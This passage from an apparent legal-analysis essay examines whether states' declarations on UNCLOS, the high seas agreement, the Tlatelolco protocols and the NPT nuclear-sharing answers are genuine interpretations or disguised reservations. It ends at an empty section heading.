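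This declaration is plainly a disguised reservation. Most of it places the constitution and existing statutes above the whole treaty, as Uruguay later did with the Rome Statute, rather than interpreting any provision. The interpretive part equates two kinds of waters that carry different rights under the Convention. The failed proposal on the territorial sea also indicates that the Philippines knew the text did not give it everything it claimed. In a 1995 International Law Commission debate that Nelson cites, Christian Tomuschat argued that if a party declared that the Convention had no effect on its constitutional rights, the declaration would be invalid and a judge "did not need to examine whether it was a reservation".

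Nelson concluded, partly for reasons of public policy, that a state making a prohibited reservation should remain bound by the whole Convention. Derek Bowett, a British scholar whom he quotes, went further and argued that a party that accepted such a reservation would essentially breach the treaty. The Philippines has since brought its law closer to the Convention without conceding the point. It redrew its baselines by statute in 2009, and in November 2024, thirty-six years after its promise to Australia, it enacted the Philippine Archipelagic Sea Lanes Act.

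### The General Assembly's calls

Since 1997 the UN General Assembly has used its yearly resolution on the oceans to call on states to bring their declarations into line with the Convention, and it later asked them to withdraw any that did not conform. Nelson cites four such resolutions from 1997 to 2000. In 1998 the UN Secretary-General estimated that at least 14 of the 46 declarations made on ratification or accession did not seem to conform to Article 310 or to have any other legal basis. These included seven of the 18 made before the Convention entered into force in 1994 and seven of the 28 made afterwards. The proportion fell, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

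The calls have achieved little. Bangladesh ratified in July 2001, after all four resolutions, and still included its statements on warships and exercises. The Algerian and Chinese declarations also remain in the UN's record. Nelson's examples of states withdrawing reservations come from two human rights treaties, not the law of the sea. A resolution of this kind is only a recommendation and does not name the offending states, so each government can reply, as the Philippines did to Australia, that its declaration complies. The Assembly has also focused on other issues. When it adopted the resolution again in December 2025, the main dispute was over references to sustainable development conferences, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 4 Resolutions on Ocean Governance*.

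Some governments still object individually. On 27 April 2015 the Netherlands objected to an "interpretative declaration" by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, citing Articles 309 and 310. The UN had circulated the declaration on 29 April 2014, so the objection came two days before the twelve-month deadline for objecting to a reservation. Canada instead made a general declaration when it ratified in 2003, stating that it was not bound by any past or future declaration that excluded or modified the Convention's legal effect, and that its silence was not acceptance.

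### The high seas agreement

In 2023 UN members adopted an agreement under the Law of the Sea Convention to protect marine life beyond national jurisdiction and share the benefits of its genetic resources. It entered into force on 17 January 2026. By late December 2025, 80 countries and the European Union had joined, according to the Chinese news site Dahe.cn (2025). Another 20 states joined by the end of September 2026.

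The negotiators copied the Convention's clauses on reservations and declarations. Article 70 of the new agreement, reproduced in i-law's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, forbids reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them. Article 71 allows declarations on the same condition as Article 310 of the Convention. Unlike the Convention, the agreement permits a substantive exception. Article 10 extends the agreement's rules to the use of genetic material collected before the agreement bound the party concerned, unless that party opts out when it joins. At least 22 parties have opted out, including the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and Canada. Under the Guide to Practice, this opt-out is a reservation authorized by the treaty. It allows states to refuse openly an obligation that they might otherwise have tried to avoid through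 an interpretive declaration.

Declarations under Article 71 vary widely. Australia's declaration mostly praises the Antarctic Treaty system, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* lists it, like every other statement, as a "reservation". Micronesia declared that its maritime zones would not shrink as the sea rose, and that the boundary of the high seas had to be drawn accordingly. This is a defensible interpretation, since the International Court of Justice held in July 2025 that states need not update their published baselines because of rising seas.

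China declared that marine protected areas may not include "any areas involving any claims of a State" to sovereignty or jurisdiction. Article 18 of the agreement excludes areas within national jurisdiction and prevents states from using protected areas to support or deny a claim. Under China's reading, a claim alone would be enough to exclude an area, however weak the claim was in law. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea, but on this reading the claim could still block a protected area there. The wording of Article 18 leaves some room for argument, and Viet Nam found it necessary to recall the negotiators' understanding that the conference of the parties may consider certain proposals but not decide on them. China's reading would also apply to every state's claims, which suggests that the declaration is an interpretation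 rather than a reservation.

Türkiye's declaration is harder to justify. The agreement covers the high seas and the international seabed, but Türkiye understands the high seas to mean waters more than 200 nautical miles from the baselines. But where a coastal state has not claimed an economic zone, the high seas begin much closer to shore. No point in the Mediterranean is more than 200 miles from land, so Türkiye's definition would remove all of that sea's surface waters from the agreement. This appears to modify the agreement's scope. Türkiye also declares in the same document that it will not be bound by other parties' declarations that exclude or modify the agreement's effect.

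France declared that the provisions on local communities' traditional knowledge "will be interpreted in a manner consistent with our constitutional principles". This statement is suspect by Britain's own standard, because the British list of 1997 included declarations that subordinate the interpretation of the Law of the Sea Convention to national law, "including constitutional provisions". Britain then made a similar declaration on joining in July 2026, stating that the agreement's references to the rights of indigenous peoples mean rights "bestowed by governments at the national level". Both states can argue that the passages they interpreted are too general to have a fixed meaning, which makes their statements less clearly reservations than the Philippine one.

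Chile, Greece, Mexico and Norway, like Türkiye, followed Canada's earlier example and declared that other parties' declarations of this kind would not bind them. None of the five identified a particular declaration. These blanket refusals protect a government that lacks the staff to examine every statement, but they add little in law, since silence does not amount to approval. A court also cannot learn from them what the government thinks is wrong with, for example, the Chinese reading.

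### Whether the clause restrains states

A clause like Article 310 adds no new legal rule, because Article 309 already forbids any declaration that modifies a state's obligations. The Rome Statute bans reservations but has no equivalent of Article 310, and critics of Uruguay's declaration still had the legal grounds they needed to object. Article 310 does make clear that a ban on reservations allows honest interpretations, though the International Law Commission reached the same conclusion without it.

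The clause can even help a state disguise a reservation. In 1984 Ethiopia responded to a declaration by South Yemen about islands in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. According to the Tractatenblad (1996), the Dutch government's treaty series, Ethiopia reasoned that the declaration was not a reservation because Article 309 prohibited reservations, and that as a statement under Article 310 it fell outside the Vienna rules on accepting and objecting to reservations. Ethiopia was contesting the declaration, yet its reasoning would let any state escape those rules by citing Article 310. The reference to harmonizing national laws has been used similarly. It concerns states adjusting their laws to fit the Convention, but the Philippines invoked the article for a declaration that fitted the Convention to its own laws.

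Nelson considered the proviso useful in practice, and it does give objectors a short text to cite. Australia could compare the Philippine declaration with Article 310 without having to argue about the Convention's object and purpose. But nearly a third of the declarations that the Secretary-General examined in 1998 appeared to fail the proviso's test. The proviso may still have deterred some states, since nobody knows how many more would have made such declarations without it, but governments with a strong enough interest ignored it.

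The Convention's courts have a better chance of restraining such declarations. A dispute about Article 310 is a dispute about interpreting the Convention, so one party can generally bring it without the other's further consent. Russia had declared that it did not accept compulsory procedures for disputes about law enforcement. In 2014, in a case over Russia's seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* the year before, arbitrators held that this declaration covered only the narrower group of disputes that Article 298 allows a state to exclude. They then decided the case against Russia, which had refused to take part. Such a ruling binds only the parties to the dispute, although Nelson expected it to carry weight elsewhere. However, Article 298 also lets states exclude disputes over military activities, which include many of the disputes about naval exercises.

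## Nuclear powers' declarations on the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone

The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean and, like the Law of the Sea Convention, forbids reservations. Five nuclear powers have promised to respect the zone, but four of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union) attached declarations to that promise. The countries of the region regard parts of these declarations as disguised reservations. Russia, which took over the Soviet commitments, and the other three powers have declined to change the declarations.

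### The treaty and its two protocols

Latin American governments negotiated the treaty in the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Under Article 1, members must keep all nuclear weapons out of their territories, including those that belong to others, and must not take part in any way in their use, possession or control. All 33 countries of the region have joined, with Cuba the last to do so, in 2002. The treaty also created an agency, known by its Spanish initials as OPANAL, to oversee compliance.

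Two protocols extend the arrangement to outside powers. Under Protocol I, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States keep their territories in the region free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, the five nuclear powers undertake to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations of the treaty, and, in Article 3, "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against its members. This last promise is called a negative security assurance. All five had ratified Protocol II by January 1979, according to *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a reference page by the American research group NTI.

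Article 28 of the current text (Article 27 in the original numbering), reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bans reservations: "This Treaty shall not be subject to reservations." It mentions only the treaty, but Article 4 of *Additional Protocol II to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* extends the ban to that protocol. Protocol I has no such provision, as OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges. Reservations to Protocol II are therefore forbidden, while reservations to Protocol I are invalid only if they are incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose.

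A court is unlikely to rule on whether the declarations count as reservations, because disputes under the treaty go to the International Court of Justice only if the states concerned agree.

### Attacks backed by a nuclear power

Article 3 of Protocol II has no exceptions. But when the United States ratified in 1971, it declared that it "would have to consider" armed attacks by a member with the assistance of a nuclear-weapon state "incompatible with the Contracting Party's corresponding obligations" under Article 1 of the treaty. The full declaration is in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971).

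The declaration does not state the consequences of such an attack, but the State Department had done so in 1970, when it asked the Pentagon to agree to ratification. In a memorandum enclosed with the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)*, officials argued that the United States had given its promise in return for the members' promises. A member that broke Article 1 would commit a material breach and so "enable us to treat our non-use undertaking as no longer binding". The declaration was meant to extend that principle to assisted attacks.

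The law of treaties lets a state suspend its obligations towards a party that has seriously broken its own, so the American argument works if the attack violates Article 1. A member that let an ally base nuclear missiles on its soil before an invasion would plainly be in breach. But a member that invaded a neighbour with conventional forces, using fuel and satellite pictures from a nuclear power, would break the UN Charter without breaching Article 1. It would not have received a nuclear weapon or helped anyone to use one, and Article 1 covers only nuclear weapons and materials.

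For attacks like that, the American reading goes beyond any meaning the article can reasonably bear and removes the protection that Article 3 gives. To that extent, the statement is a disguised reservation. Its wording is enough to establish this without the internal memorandum. The American sentence opens with the words "as regards the undertaking in Article 3", and an opinion about Article 1 is relevant to that undertaking only if it releases the United States from it.

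When Britain ratified both protocols in December 1969, it stated more directly that it would be free to reconsider how far Protocol II still bound it if a member committed aggression with a nuclear power's support. The Soviet Union went further when it signed Protocol II on 18 May 1978. The IAEA's *Communication reçue de l'Union des Républiques socialistes soviétiques* (1978) contains the declaration in French translation. The Soviet Union reserved the right to reconsider its obligations after aggression of this kind, and also after any other act by a member that was inconsistent with its non-nuclear status. It also reserved the right to reconsider its position on the protocol if another nuclear power violated it, so Bolivia, for example, could lose the Soviet promise because of a violation by the United States.

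A state that reserves a right to "reconsider" may only be warning that it would withdraw, which Protocol II allows on three months' notice if events threaten the party's supreme interests. In a 1978 telegram to its embassies in London and Paris, the US Department of State wrote that the Soviet declaration might express a view of the law, or might only indicate how Moscow would react to acts it found politically objectionable. The department did not want to characterize the statement "one way or the other".

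The British and Soviet statements are more naturally read as reservations. The protocol already gave both governments a right of withdrawal, so the statements add something only if they let a government act at once during a war, without waiting three months, and that would make them reservations. They can also be read more mildly as announcements of policy, and the Guide's presumption for treaties that ban reservations favours that reading in doubtful cases.

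### France's conditional declaration

France signed Protocol II in July 1973 and declared that the promise in Article 3 did not prevent it from fully exercising its right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Article 22 of the treaty gives this reading some support, because it provides that nothing in the treaty impairs rights under the Charter. Still, states often give up a weapon but keep the right to defend themselves by other means, as parties to the ban on chemical weapons have done.

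The French reading also leaves very little of the promise not to use nuclear weapons. The UN Charter already forbids nearly all uses of force except self-defence, so if the promise does not apply when France is defending itself, it prohibits almost no use that would otherwise be lawful. OPANAL's 2025 list of "de facto reservations" omits the French statement, although there is a good case for including it.

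In the declaration's final and best-known clause, France said that if any party to the treaty or to Protocol II contested its interpretation, even in part, France would regard both agreements as having no effect between itself and that state. This clause has become the standard example of a conditional interpretive declaration because it states the condition so explicitly.

Most states that attach an interpretation to a treaty do not say whether they would have joined without it. The United States, for example, informed the UN that it had ratified Protocol II "subject to the understandings and declarations" it had attached, according to the UN General Assembly's *Status of the Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 2666 (XXV)* (1971). "Subject to" suggests a condition, but the United States, unlike France, did not specify what would happen if another state rejected one of its understandings.

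Protocol II bans reservations, and conditional declarations follow the same rules, so the ban should invalidate the whole French declaration, including any parts that interpret the treaty correctly. A state is usually presumed to remain bound without its invalid declaration, but that presumption may not hold here because France announced a contrary intention in advance. A Latin American government that successfully challenges the French reading may therefore lose France's commitment under the protocol. So far this danger seems only theoretical, since OPANAL's members have publicly disputed the nuclear powers' declarations for years and the agency still counted France as a party to both protocols in 2025.

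### Transit and territory

Other parts of the declarations are real interpretations. The clearest case concerns transit, the passage of foreign ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons through members' ports, waters and airspace. The treaty does not mention transit. The Preparatory Commission, which negotiated the treaty, interpreted it as leaving each member the power "to grant or deny non-Contracting Parties transit and transport privileges", and the United States took note of this interpretation in its declaration.

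The negotiating record supports this. According to Richardson's memorandum, Argentina asked the commission to prohibit transit, and the commission refused. In its Final Act, the commission recorded that members could not transport nuclear weapons themselves, because that would be a form of possession, but it left transit by other states to the general rules of international law.

Early practice also supports the American reading of the treaty. In April 1969 Mexico, the treaty's depositary, sent the United States a note asking for an assurance that it would not request port visits or overflights for ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. American warships were then making about 60 visits a year to Mexican ports. The two governments agreed that the United States would leave the note unanswered and keep requesting clearance as before, and Mexico indicated that it would grant the requests.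 The Mexican foreign minister also agreed with the American reading.

The Soviet Union took the opposite view in 1978, declaring that transit authorization "in any form would be contrary to the purposes of the Treaty". This too was an interpretation, though a weak one given the negotiating record. It would have tightened the rules for every member without relieving the Soviet Union of any obligation.

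The United States drafted a reply that is a clear example of opposition. In it, the United States disagreed with the Soviet view, repeated its own, and maintained that the Soviet statement "in no way affects the legal rights and obligations of any party". According to the Department of State, American diplomats also urged Moscow not to repeat the declaration when it ratified, and encouraged Britain and France to send similar replies. The Soviet statement on ratification that December did not mention transit. If the earlier declaration had been a reservation, this omission would have ended it. But an interpretation needs no confirmation, so the Soviet reading remained on record, whatever its value.

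The American statement about territory is harder to classify. Under Article 3 of the treaty, a member's territory includes any space over which it exercises sovereignty "in accordance with its own legislation". During the negotiations, the United States had suggested deleting this phrase because it would not recognize the 200-mile territorial seas that Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama and Peru claimed. The phrase stayed, and the United States then declared that it understood the words to cover only legislation compatible with international law.

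A state invites suspicion when it reads into a text what it failed to obtain in negotiations, as the Philippines did with its declaration on the law of the sea. The American reading is still reasonable, because no state can enlarge its territory at the expense of others just by passing a law. OPANAL does not count this reading as a de facto reservation.

Both superpowers also declared that the treaty prohibits members from setting off their own nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Article 18 appears to allow these explosions, but only in accordance with Articles 1 and 5, and Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon broadly enough to include most such devices. Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua disagreed with the superpowers' reading. That reading is still a genuine interpretation, because it concerns what the members may do and does not reduce the superpowers' own obligations.

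The United States undertook to treat the territories that other states had placed under Protocol I in the same way as the territories of the treaty's members. Protocol II does not require this, so the undertaking is an extra commitment and not a reservation.

### The zone's reach over the high seas

Article 4 of the treaty defines the zone in two stages. At first the zone covered only the members' territories. It was then to expand to an area, mostly open ocean, that extends to 150 degrees west in the Pacific, 20 degrees west in the Atlantic and 60 degrees south. This expansion required every state in the region to join, the outside powers to ratify both protocols and the members to accept international inspections. According to OPANAL, the last of these conditions was met in 2002.

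The Soviet Union declared that by signing it did not recognize any extension of the zone beyond the members' land, airspace and territorial waters. France made a statement about the same paragraph when it signed Protocol I on 2 March 1979, and OPANAL treats that statement as another refusal to recognize the zone.

The second stage in Article 4 cannot be read as confining the zone to territorial waters, so the Soviet statement rejects part of the article rather than interpreting it. Moscow could object that a regional treaty cannot close the high seas to the navies of states that have not agreed to it, but a nuclear power that joins Protocol II has agreed to respect the zone as the treaty defines it. OPANAL also maintains that the zone involves no claim of sovereignty or jurisdiction over the sea.

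It is less clear how much the Soviet Union was refusing. Article 1 requires members to keep nuclear weapons out of "their respective territories", and it is hard to say which duty a foreign submarine in the middle of the Pacific would break. If the larger zone adds duties for outside powers, the Soviet paragraph is a forbidden reservation; otherwise, it removes no duty. OPANAL would have a stronger case if it explained what the nuclear powers must do or stop doing in the oceanic part of the zone.

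France attached its statement to Protocol I, so the treaty's ban on reservations does not apply to it, even if it is a reservation. OPANAL would have to show that the statement defeats the object and purpose of Protocol I, which is to keep territories such as Martinique and French Guiana free of nuclear weapons. France can accept that obligation in full and still reject the larger zone at sea. OPANAL says the French and Russian statements contradict "a fundamental clause of the Treaty", but that argument is much easier to make against Russia.

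### OPANAL's campaign

OPANAL's General Conference, where all members sit, adopted resolutions on the declarations in 2003 and 2009. In 2010, states from all the nuclear-weapon-free zones met in New York and called on the nuclear powers to withdraw their reservations. On 19 November 2014, the General Conference asked OPANAL's secretary-general for an action plan to persuade the four governments to review or withdraw their declarations.

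OPANAL members approached Russia and France in 2016, and in 2019 decided to approach the United States and Britain again. OPANAL's *Memorandum of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) reported that the replies, "when received", had not been positive. It also argued that the declarations "limit, in some cases, such commitments and, therefore, constitute reservations". The UN General Assembly supported the campaign in 2016 and 2019 with resolutions that encouraged the four states to review their declarations. The nuclear powers could allow the resolutions to be adopted without a vote because they asked only for a review.

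The agency also drafted replacement texts based on the Guide to Practice, which it called "adjustments". The drafts for Russia and France would replace their paragraphs on the zone with a joint statement that the zone implies no claim of sovereignty and is consistent with the law of the sea. Another draft would replace the Soviet paragraph on assisted aggression.

The drafts for Britain and the United States are more tactful. They would keep the old paragraphs, and the parties would agree on a "legitimate interpretation" of them. Under that interpretation, a violation of the treaty or of Protocol II would count as a rupture of the whole regime, but the text would not release anyone from the promise not to use nuclear weapons. Either government could therefore accept its draft without admitting that it had made a forbidden reservation. Both would still lose what they wanted from their declarations,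 which is probably why the more tactful approach did not work.

On 17 November 2022 the General Conference mandated OPANAL's Council to "engage in a constructive dialogue" with the United States, Britain, France and Russia and look for a mutually agreed solution. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports that the Council had begun talks with three of them by May 2023. It also says that the French and Russian declarations contained "reservations to the zone of application". It does not say this of the American and British declarations, but it was written for a UN report on the oceans and so naturally focused on the zone's limits. In 2025 the agency added the American, British and Russian statements on assisted aggression to its list of de facto reservations.

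The four governments told OPANAL that their declarations remained valid and that they did not plan to update or withdraw them. In a communiqué for the treaty's anniversary on 14 February 2026, OPANAL (2026) called on them "once again" to revise or eliminate declarations "contrary to the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

Any reservation to Protocol II has been legally void from the beginning, regardless of what the nuclear powers say or how long the members stayed silent. But a nuclear-armed government that has kept a declaration for half a century will presumably act on it in a crisis, and a finding that it was void would come too late to help.

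In its 2025 paper, OPANAL suggested that the zones study "advisory or jurisdictional mechanisms". One possibility is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which the UN General Assembly can request without the nuclear powers' consent. The opinion would not bind them, but they would find it harder to insist that their declarations only interpret the text. The Court might, however, agree with some of those interpretations.

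### Why the nuclear powers keep them

The American memorandum of 1970 gives the clearest account of what a nuclear power gains from such statements. The United States wanted to avoid endorsing 200-mile territorial seas, to continue its port visits and overflights, and to be free to respond if a Latin American country attacked with Soviet help.

The officials thought the United States would give up little by making the promise. They found it hard to imagine the United States wanting to use nuclear weapons against a member that was keeping its obligations "as understood by the United States". That phrase matters because the declaration determines which members count as keeping their obligations. The officials also called the promise acceptable "in this particular case", partly because of the country's historic relationship with its neighbours, which suggests they did not want the promise to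 become a model for other regions.

The Senate attached the understandings when it consented to ratification, so a later president would find it awkward to drop them without the Senate. By 1978 the State Department was also emphasizing that the United States had explicitly relied on its interpretation of transit when it ratified.

French and Russian motives are easier to infer from the declarations themselves. France did not want any treaty to limit nuclear deterrence in self-defence, and the Soviet Union, whose navy operated worldwide, had reason to resist any regional claim over the high seas. All four governments also have little to gain by withdrawing their declarations. They would give up a freedom they might one day want, whereas keeping the declarations brings an annual complaint from countries with which they otherwise have good relations.

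Some of these reasons justify only part of the declarations. The United States could keep its statements on transit and territory, which are sound interpretations, and withdraw the sentence on assisted attacks. The law on material breach would still release it from its promise to a member that brought nuclear weapons into the zone.

### The Southeast Asian protocol

In Southeast Asia, the dispute arose before the nuclear powers had signed. Ten countries agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the 1995 Treaty of Bangkok. Under its protocol, the five nuclear powers would also promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but they objected from the start to the zone's inclusion of the members' exclusive economic zones and continental shelves.

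After long negotiations, the five nuclear powers were due to sign in Phnom Penh in July 2012. Britain, France and Russia then disclosed the reservations they planned to attach, on subjects including self-defence and the passage of ships and aircraft. The Southeast Asian governments postponed the ceremony. They later considered letting individual nuclear powers sign separately if each first assured them in writing that it would make no reservations. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister announced that China had committed to signing on those terms, but none of the five had signed by then.

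The Southeast Asian governments saw the reservations in advance and refused them, so they have avoided the argument that has occupied OPANAL for decades. But they also have no binding promise under the protocol. Latin America has had promises from all five nuclear powers since 1979. Even as those powers read them, the promises protect a member that has not attacked anyone and has kept nuclear weapons off its soil, except that the Soviet text might release Russia because of another power's misconduct.

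## The nuclear-sharing understanding and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear powers formally attached their readings of the Latin American protocol to their signatures and ratifications, where any government could find and dispute them. The United States, however, never lodged a declaration of its most important reading of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT), which was that the treaty allowed American nuclear weapons to stay in Europe under its arrangements with NATO allies. Instead, it set out this reading in answers to allies' questions, showed the answers to the Soviet Union and later put them in the record of a congressional hearing. NATO governments still defend the arrangements as lawful.

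### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, directly or indirectly "to any recipient whatsoever". Nor may it help, encourage or induce any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Under Article II, parties without nuclear weapons may not accept such a transfer, make or otherwise acquire these weapons or devices, or seek help in making them. The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control", and neither article mentions war.

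The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1970) has eleven articles, none of which deals with reservations. States could therefore make reservations that were compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Few reservations to Articles I and II would be compatible, since the ban on transfers is the treaty's central obligation. A party can also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

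### How NATO shares nuclear weapons

NATO decided in December 1957 to keep stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe, and by 1960 the United States had thousands there. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), written by a NATO official in a personal capacity, explains and defends the system. American forces keep custody of the warheads on the territory of an ally that agrees to host them. The ally can own the aircraft or missiles that would carry them, and its crews train for the task. In a war, the US president could release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American. The warheads could be armed and fitted to an ally's aircraft only after that release, and from that point they would be under NATO's control.

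In peacetime the arrangement fits Articles I and II well, because the United States keeps custody of the warheads. In wartime, however, a Dutch or German pilot might take off carrying an American nuclear bomb, which looks much more like a transfer.

### Four questions and four answers

The Soviet Union at first insisted that non-nuclear states should have no access to nuclear weapons in any form, according to *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute. The Soviets particularly feared that West Germany would gain access through the multilateral force, a jointly manned NATO nuclear force that the United States had proposed.

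American and Soviet diplomats settled most of the text in New York in September 1966. The Soviet side dropped proposed bans on "participation in" nuclear arrangements, "access" to the weapons, training in their use and their "emplacement" on allied territory. In return, it obtained a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ruled out the multilateral force. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed that the treaty should cover warheads but not their delivery vehicles. According to Alberque, both sides also accepted that it would not govern control over the weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off".

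West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviet Union had understood, and in January 1967 it put twelve detailed questions to the United States, which reduced them to four and discussed its answers with the NATO allies in April.

The first question was what a party could transfer. The United States answered that the treaty prohibited transferring bombs and warheads, or control over them, but not aircraft or missiles without warheads. It added that the treaty dealt "only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". It answered the second question by saying that allies could consult and plan together on nuclear defence as long as no transfer resulted.

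The third question concerned American weapons on the territory of non-nuclear allies. The United States answered that the treaty did not deal with such deployments, because they involved no transfer of weapons or control before a decision to go to war. After such a decision, it added, "the treaty would no longer be controlling".

The fourth question was whether Europe could unite if one of the uniting states had nuclear weapons. The United States said that a new federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of the states that formed it, in practice Britain or France. The new state would have to control its own defence and all foreign policy relating to external security, but it would not have to take over every function of government. The treaty would still forbid transfers of nuclear weapons to a multilateral body, such as a committee of European governments.

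On 28 April 1967 William Foster, the chief American negotiator, gave the questions and answers to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman of the disarmament committee in Geneva. Roshchin took them without comment, and Soviet delegates did not mention NATO or the answers in their later statements to the committee. American officials had hoped for this "silence, or non-contradiction". Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned that if the two governments publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point, it would be "hard to see how we could pretend there was a treaty".

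That August the State Department also sent its embassies in non-NATO countries an explanation of the draft treaty to present to governments there. The National Security Archive's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* reproduces this document, which included some of the interpretive material that NATO members had already received. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and on 9 July the administration put the four answers in the congressional record during ratification hearings.

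### What West Germany, Italy and Japan lodged

Three American allies lodged statements, which were mostly statements of policy. All three called for nuclear disarmament. West Germany declared that signing did not mean recognizing East Germany. The Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de niet-verspreiding van kernwapens* (1970) contains Japan's signing statement of February 1970, which called the treaty discriminatory and said the nuclear powers "must not have recourse to the use of nuclear weapons" against states without them. The NPT contains no such promise, so at most Japan was proposing to add one. When Japan ratified in 1976, it mainly expressed hopes and urged other states to act.

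Other passages were clarifications. Japan and West Germany both maintained that the treaty did not restrict peaceful nuclear research, which Article IV largely confirms. Of the three, Italy came closest to depositing the American answers when it took note of the treaty's "full compatibility" with "existing security commitments", but it did not name the commitments or mention war.

West Germany's statements are harder to classify because the language versions differ. When it ratified on 2 May 1975, it summarized in German the *Voraussetzungen* (prerequisites) under which it was becoming a party. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976) prints the German text with an English translation supplied by the British government, which uses "the understanding on which", and a French translation, which uses *conditions*. Readers of the German or French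 would suspect a conditional interpretive declaration, but readers of the English would probably see an ordinary one.

The German text should carry the most weight because West Germany wrote it. But a conditional declaration must also insist on a specific interpretation, and most of the six points only express expectations, such as that NATO would continue to ensure the country's security. The best candidate is the third point, that no provision may be interpreted in a way that hampers European unification. Even there, West Germany did not say what would happen if another party disagreed, whereas France had done so when it signed the Latin American protocol.

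West Germany's longer statement of 1969 included firmer conditions. IALANA, a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons, reprinted the English text in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). West Germany would not ratify until the European Atomic Energy Community had agreed on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a condition that affected only when it would join. It also said that, for the "equipment or material" covered by the export rules, it would accept only definitions it had expressly approved. This second condition is closer to a reservation, since it gives one party a veto over what the words mean for it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein later made similar claims.

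One paragraph of Italy's declaration fits none of these categories. In May 1975 Italy declared that Articles I and II covered only explosive devices "not different from nuclear armaments". It added that if technology ever produced peaceful devices that were different, the bans on making and using them would "no longer apply". The Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de niet-verspreiding van kernwapens* (1978) contains the full declaration.

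Italy's paragraph is best classified as a disguised reservation. The treaty prohibits "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, with no exception for a new kind. Article V also lets non-nuclear states obtain the benefits of peaceful explosions through international procedures, which would be odd if they could build the devices themselves. Italy could reply that its paragraph did not reduce its obligations in 1975 because no such device existed, but it was still claiming an exemption for the future.

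The United States answered on 4 August 1975 that any foreseeable device of this kind could serve as a weapon. It considered Italy "bound by all the terms of the Treaty without exception". Britain said on 30 June 1976 that it could not agree with the Italian interpretation. As a depositary, it had received the declaration almost fourteen months earlier. Under the later Guide to Practice, that would have been too late for an objection to a reservation to have full effect, but not too late to oppose an interpretation.

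### Was it a shared reading?

The argument for the American answers is strongest against Russia. Soviet negotiators asked for wording that would have banned stationing and training, then gave it up. Moscow received the American reading in writing fourteen months before signature and did not contest it. If silence can ever amount to acquiescence, it should here, because the reading was specific and Moscow had every reason to object if it disagreed. The bargain still left some matters unsettled. Gromyko had reserved the right to return to the subject of consultation, and Foster warned the West Germans not to expect the Soviets to be "enthusiastic" about some of the interpretations.

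Defenders of sharing can also argue that the other parties knew about the reading when they joined. More than fifty states signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eight days before the answers entered the congressional record, but signing did not bind them to it. The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* show that only Ireland had ratified by 9 July, so every other party took on its obligations after the answers were public.

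An interpretation becomes the agreed reading of a treaty only if every party approves it, and knowing about it does not amount to approval. Most of the roughly 190 parties never approved this one, and some may not have known about it. Foreign ministries had no particular reason to search the record of an American hearing, and no depositary had sent them the answers as a statement requiring a response. The private talks in New York are useful evidence of what two governments intended, but the other members of the Geneva committee did not take part.

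The wartime part of the third answer raises a more serious problem. Article I forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" and has no exception for war. In private, the two governments had discussed a general war, but the published answer refers only to a decision to go to war, which could include a much smaller conflict. The United States and its allies would make that decision themselves, and could set the treaty aside at once instead of giving three months' notice of withdrawal. By claiming a wartime exception, the United States also comes close to conceding that releasing the warheads would be a transfer, since otherwise it would not need the exception.

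In a 1966 letter to the Soviet premier, President Lyndon Johnson defined proliferation more narrowly. He wrote that it occurred when a non-nuclear country could fire nuclear weapons "without the explicit concurrent decision of an existing nuclear nation". By that definition, it is not proliferation when an American president releases a bomb for an allied pilot to drop. This is a sensible definition of the danger, but the negotiators did not write it into the treaty. Article I prohibits transfers even when the nuclear power consents, as it does whenever it deliberately hands over a weapon.

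The peacetime half of the reading is therefore a sound interpretation, but the wartime half changes the obligation. Governments may not worry about the NPT during a nuclear war, as a defender could argue, but that prediction about their behavior does not show that the treaty allows what they would do.

### Later challenges

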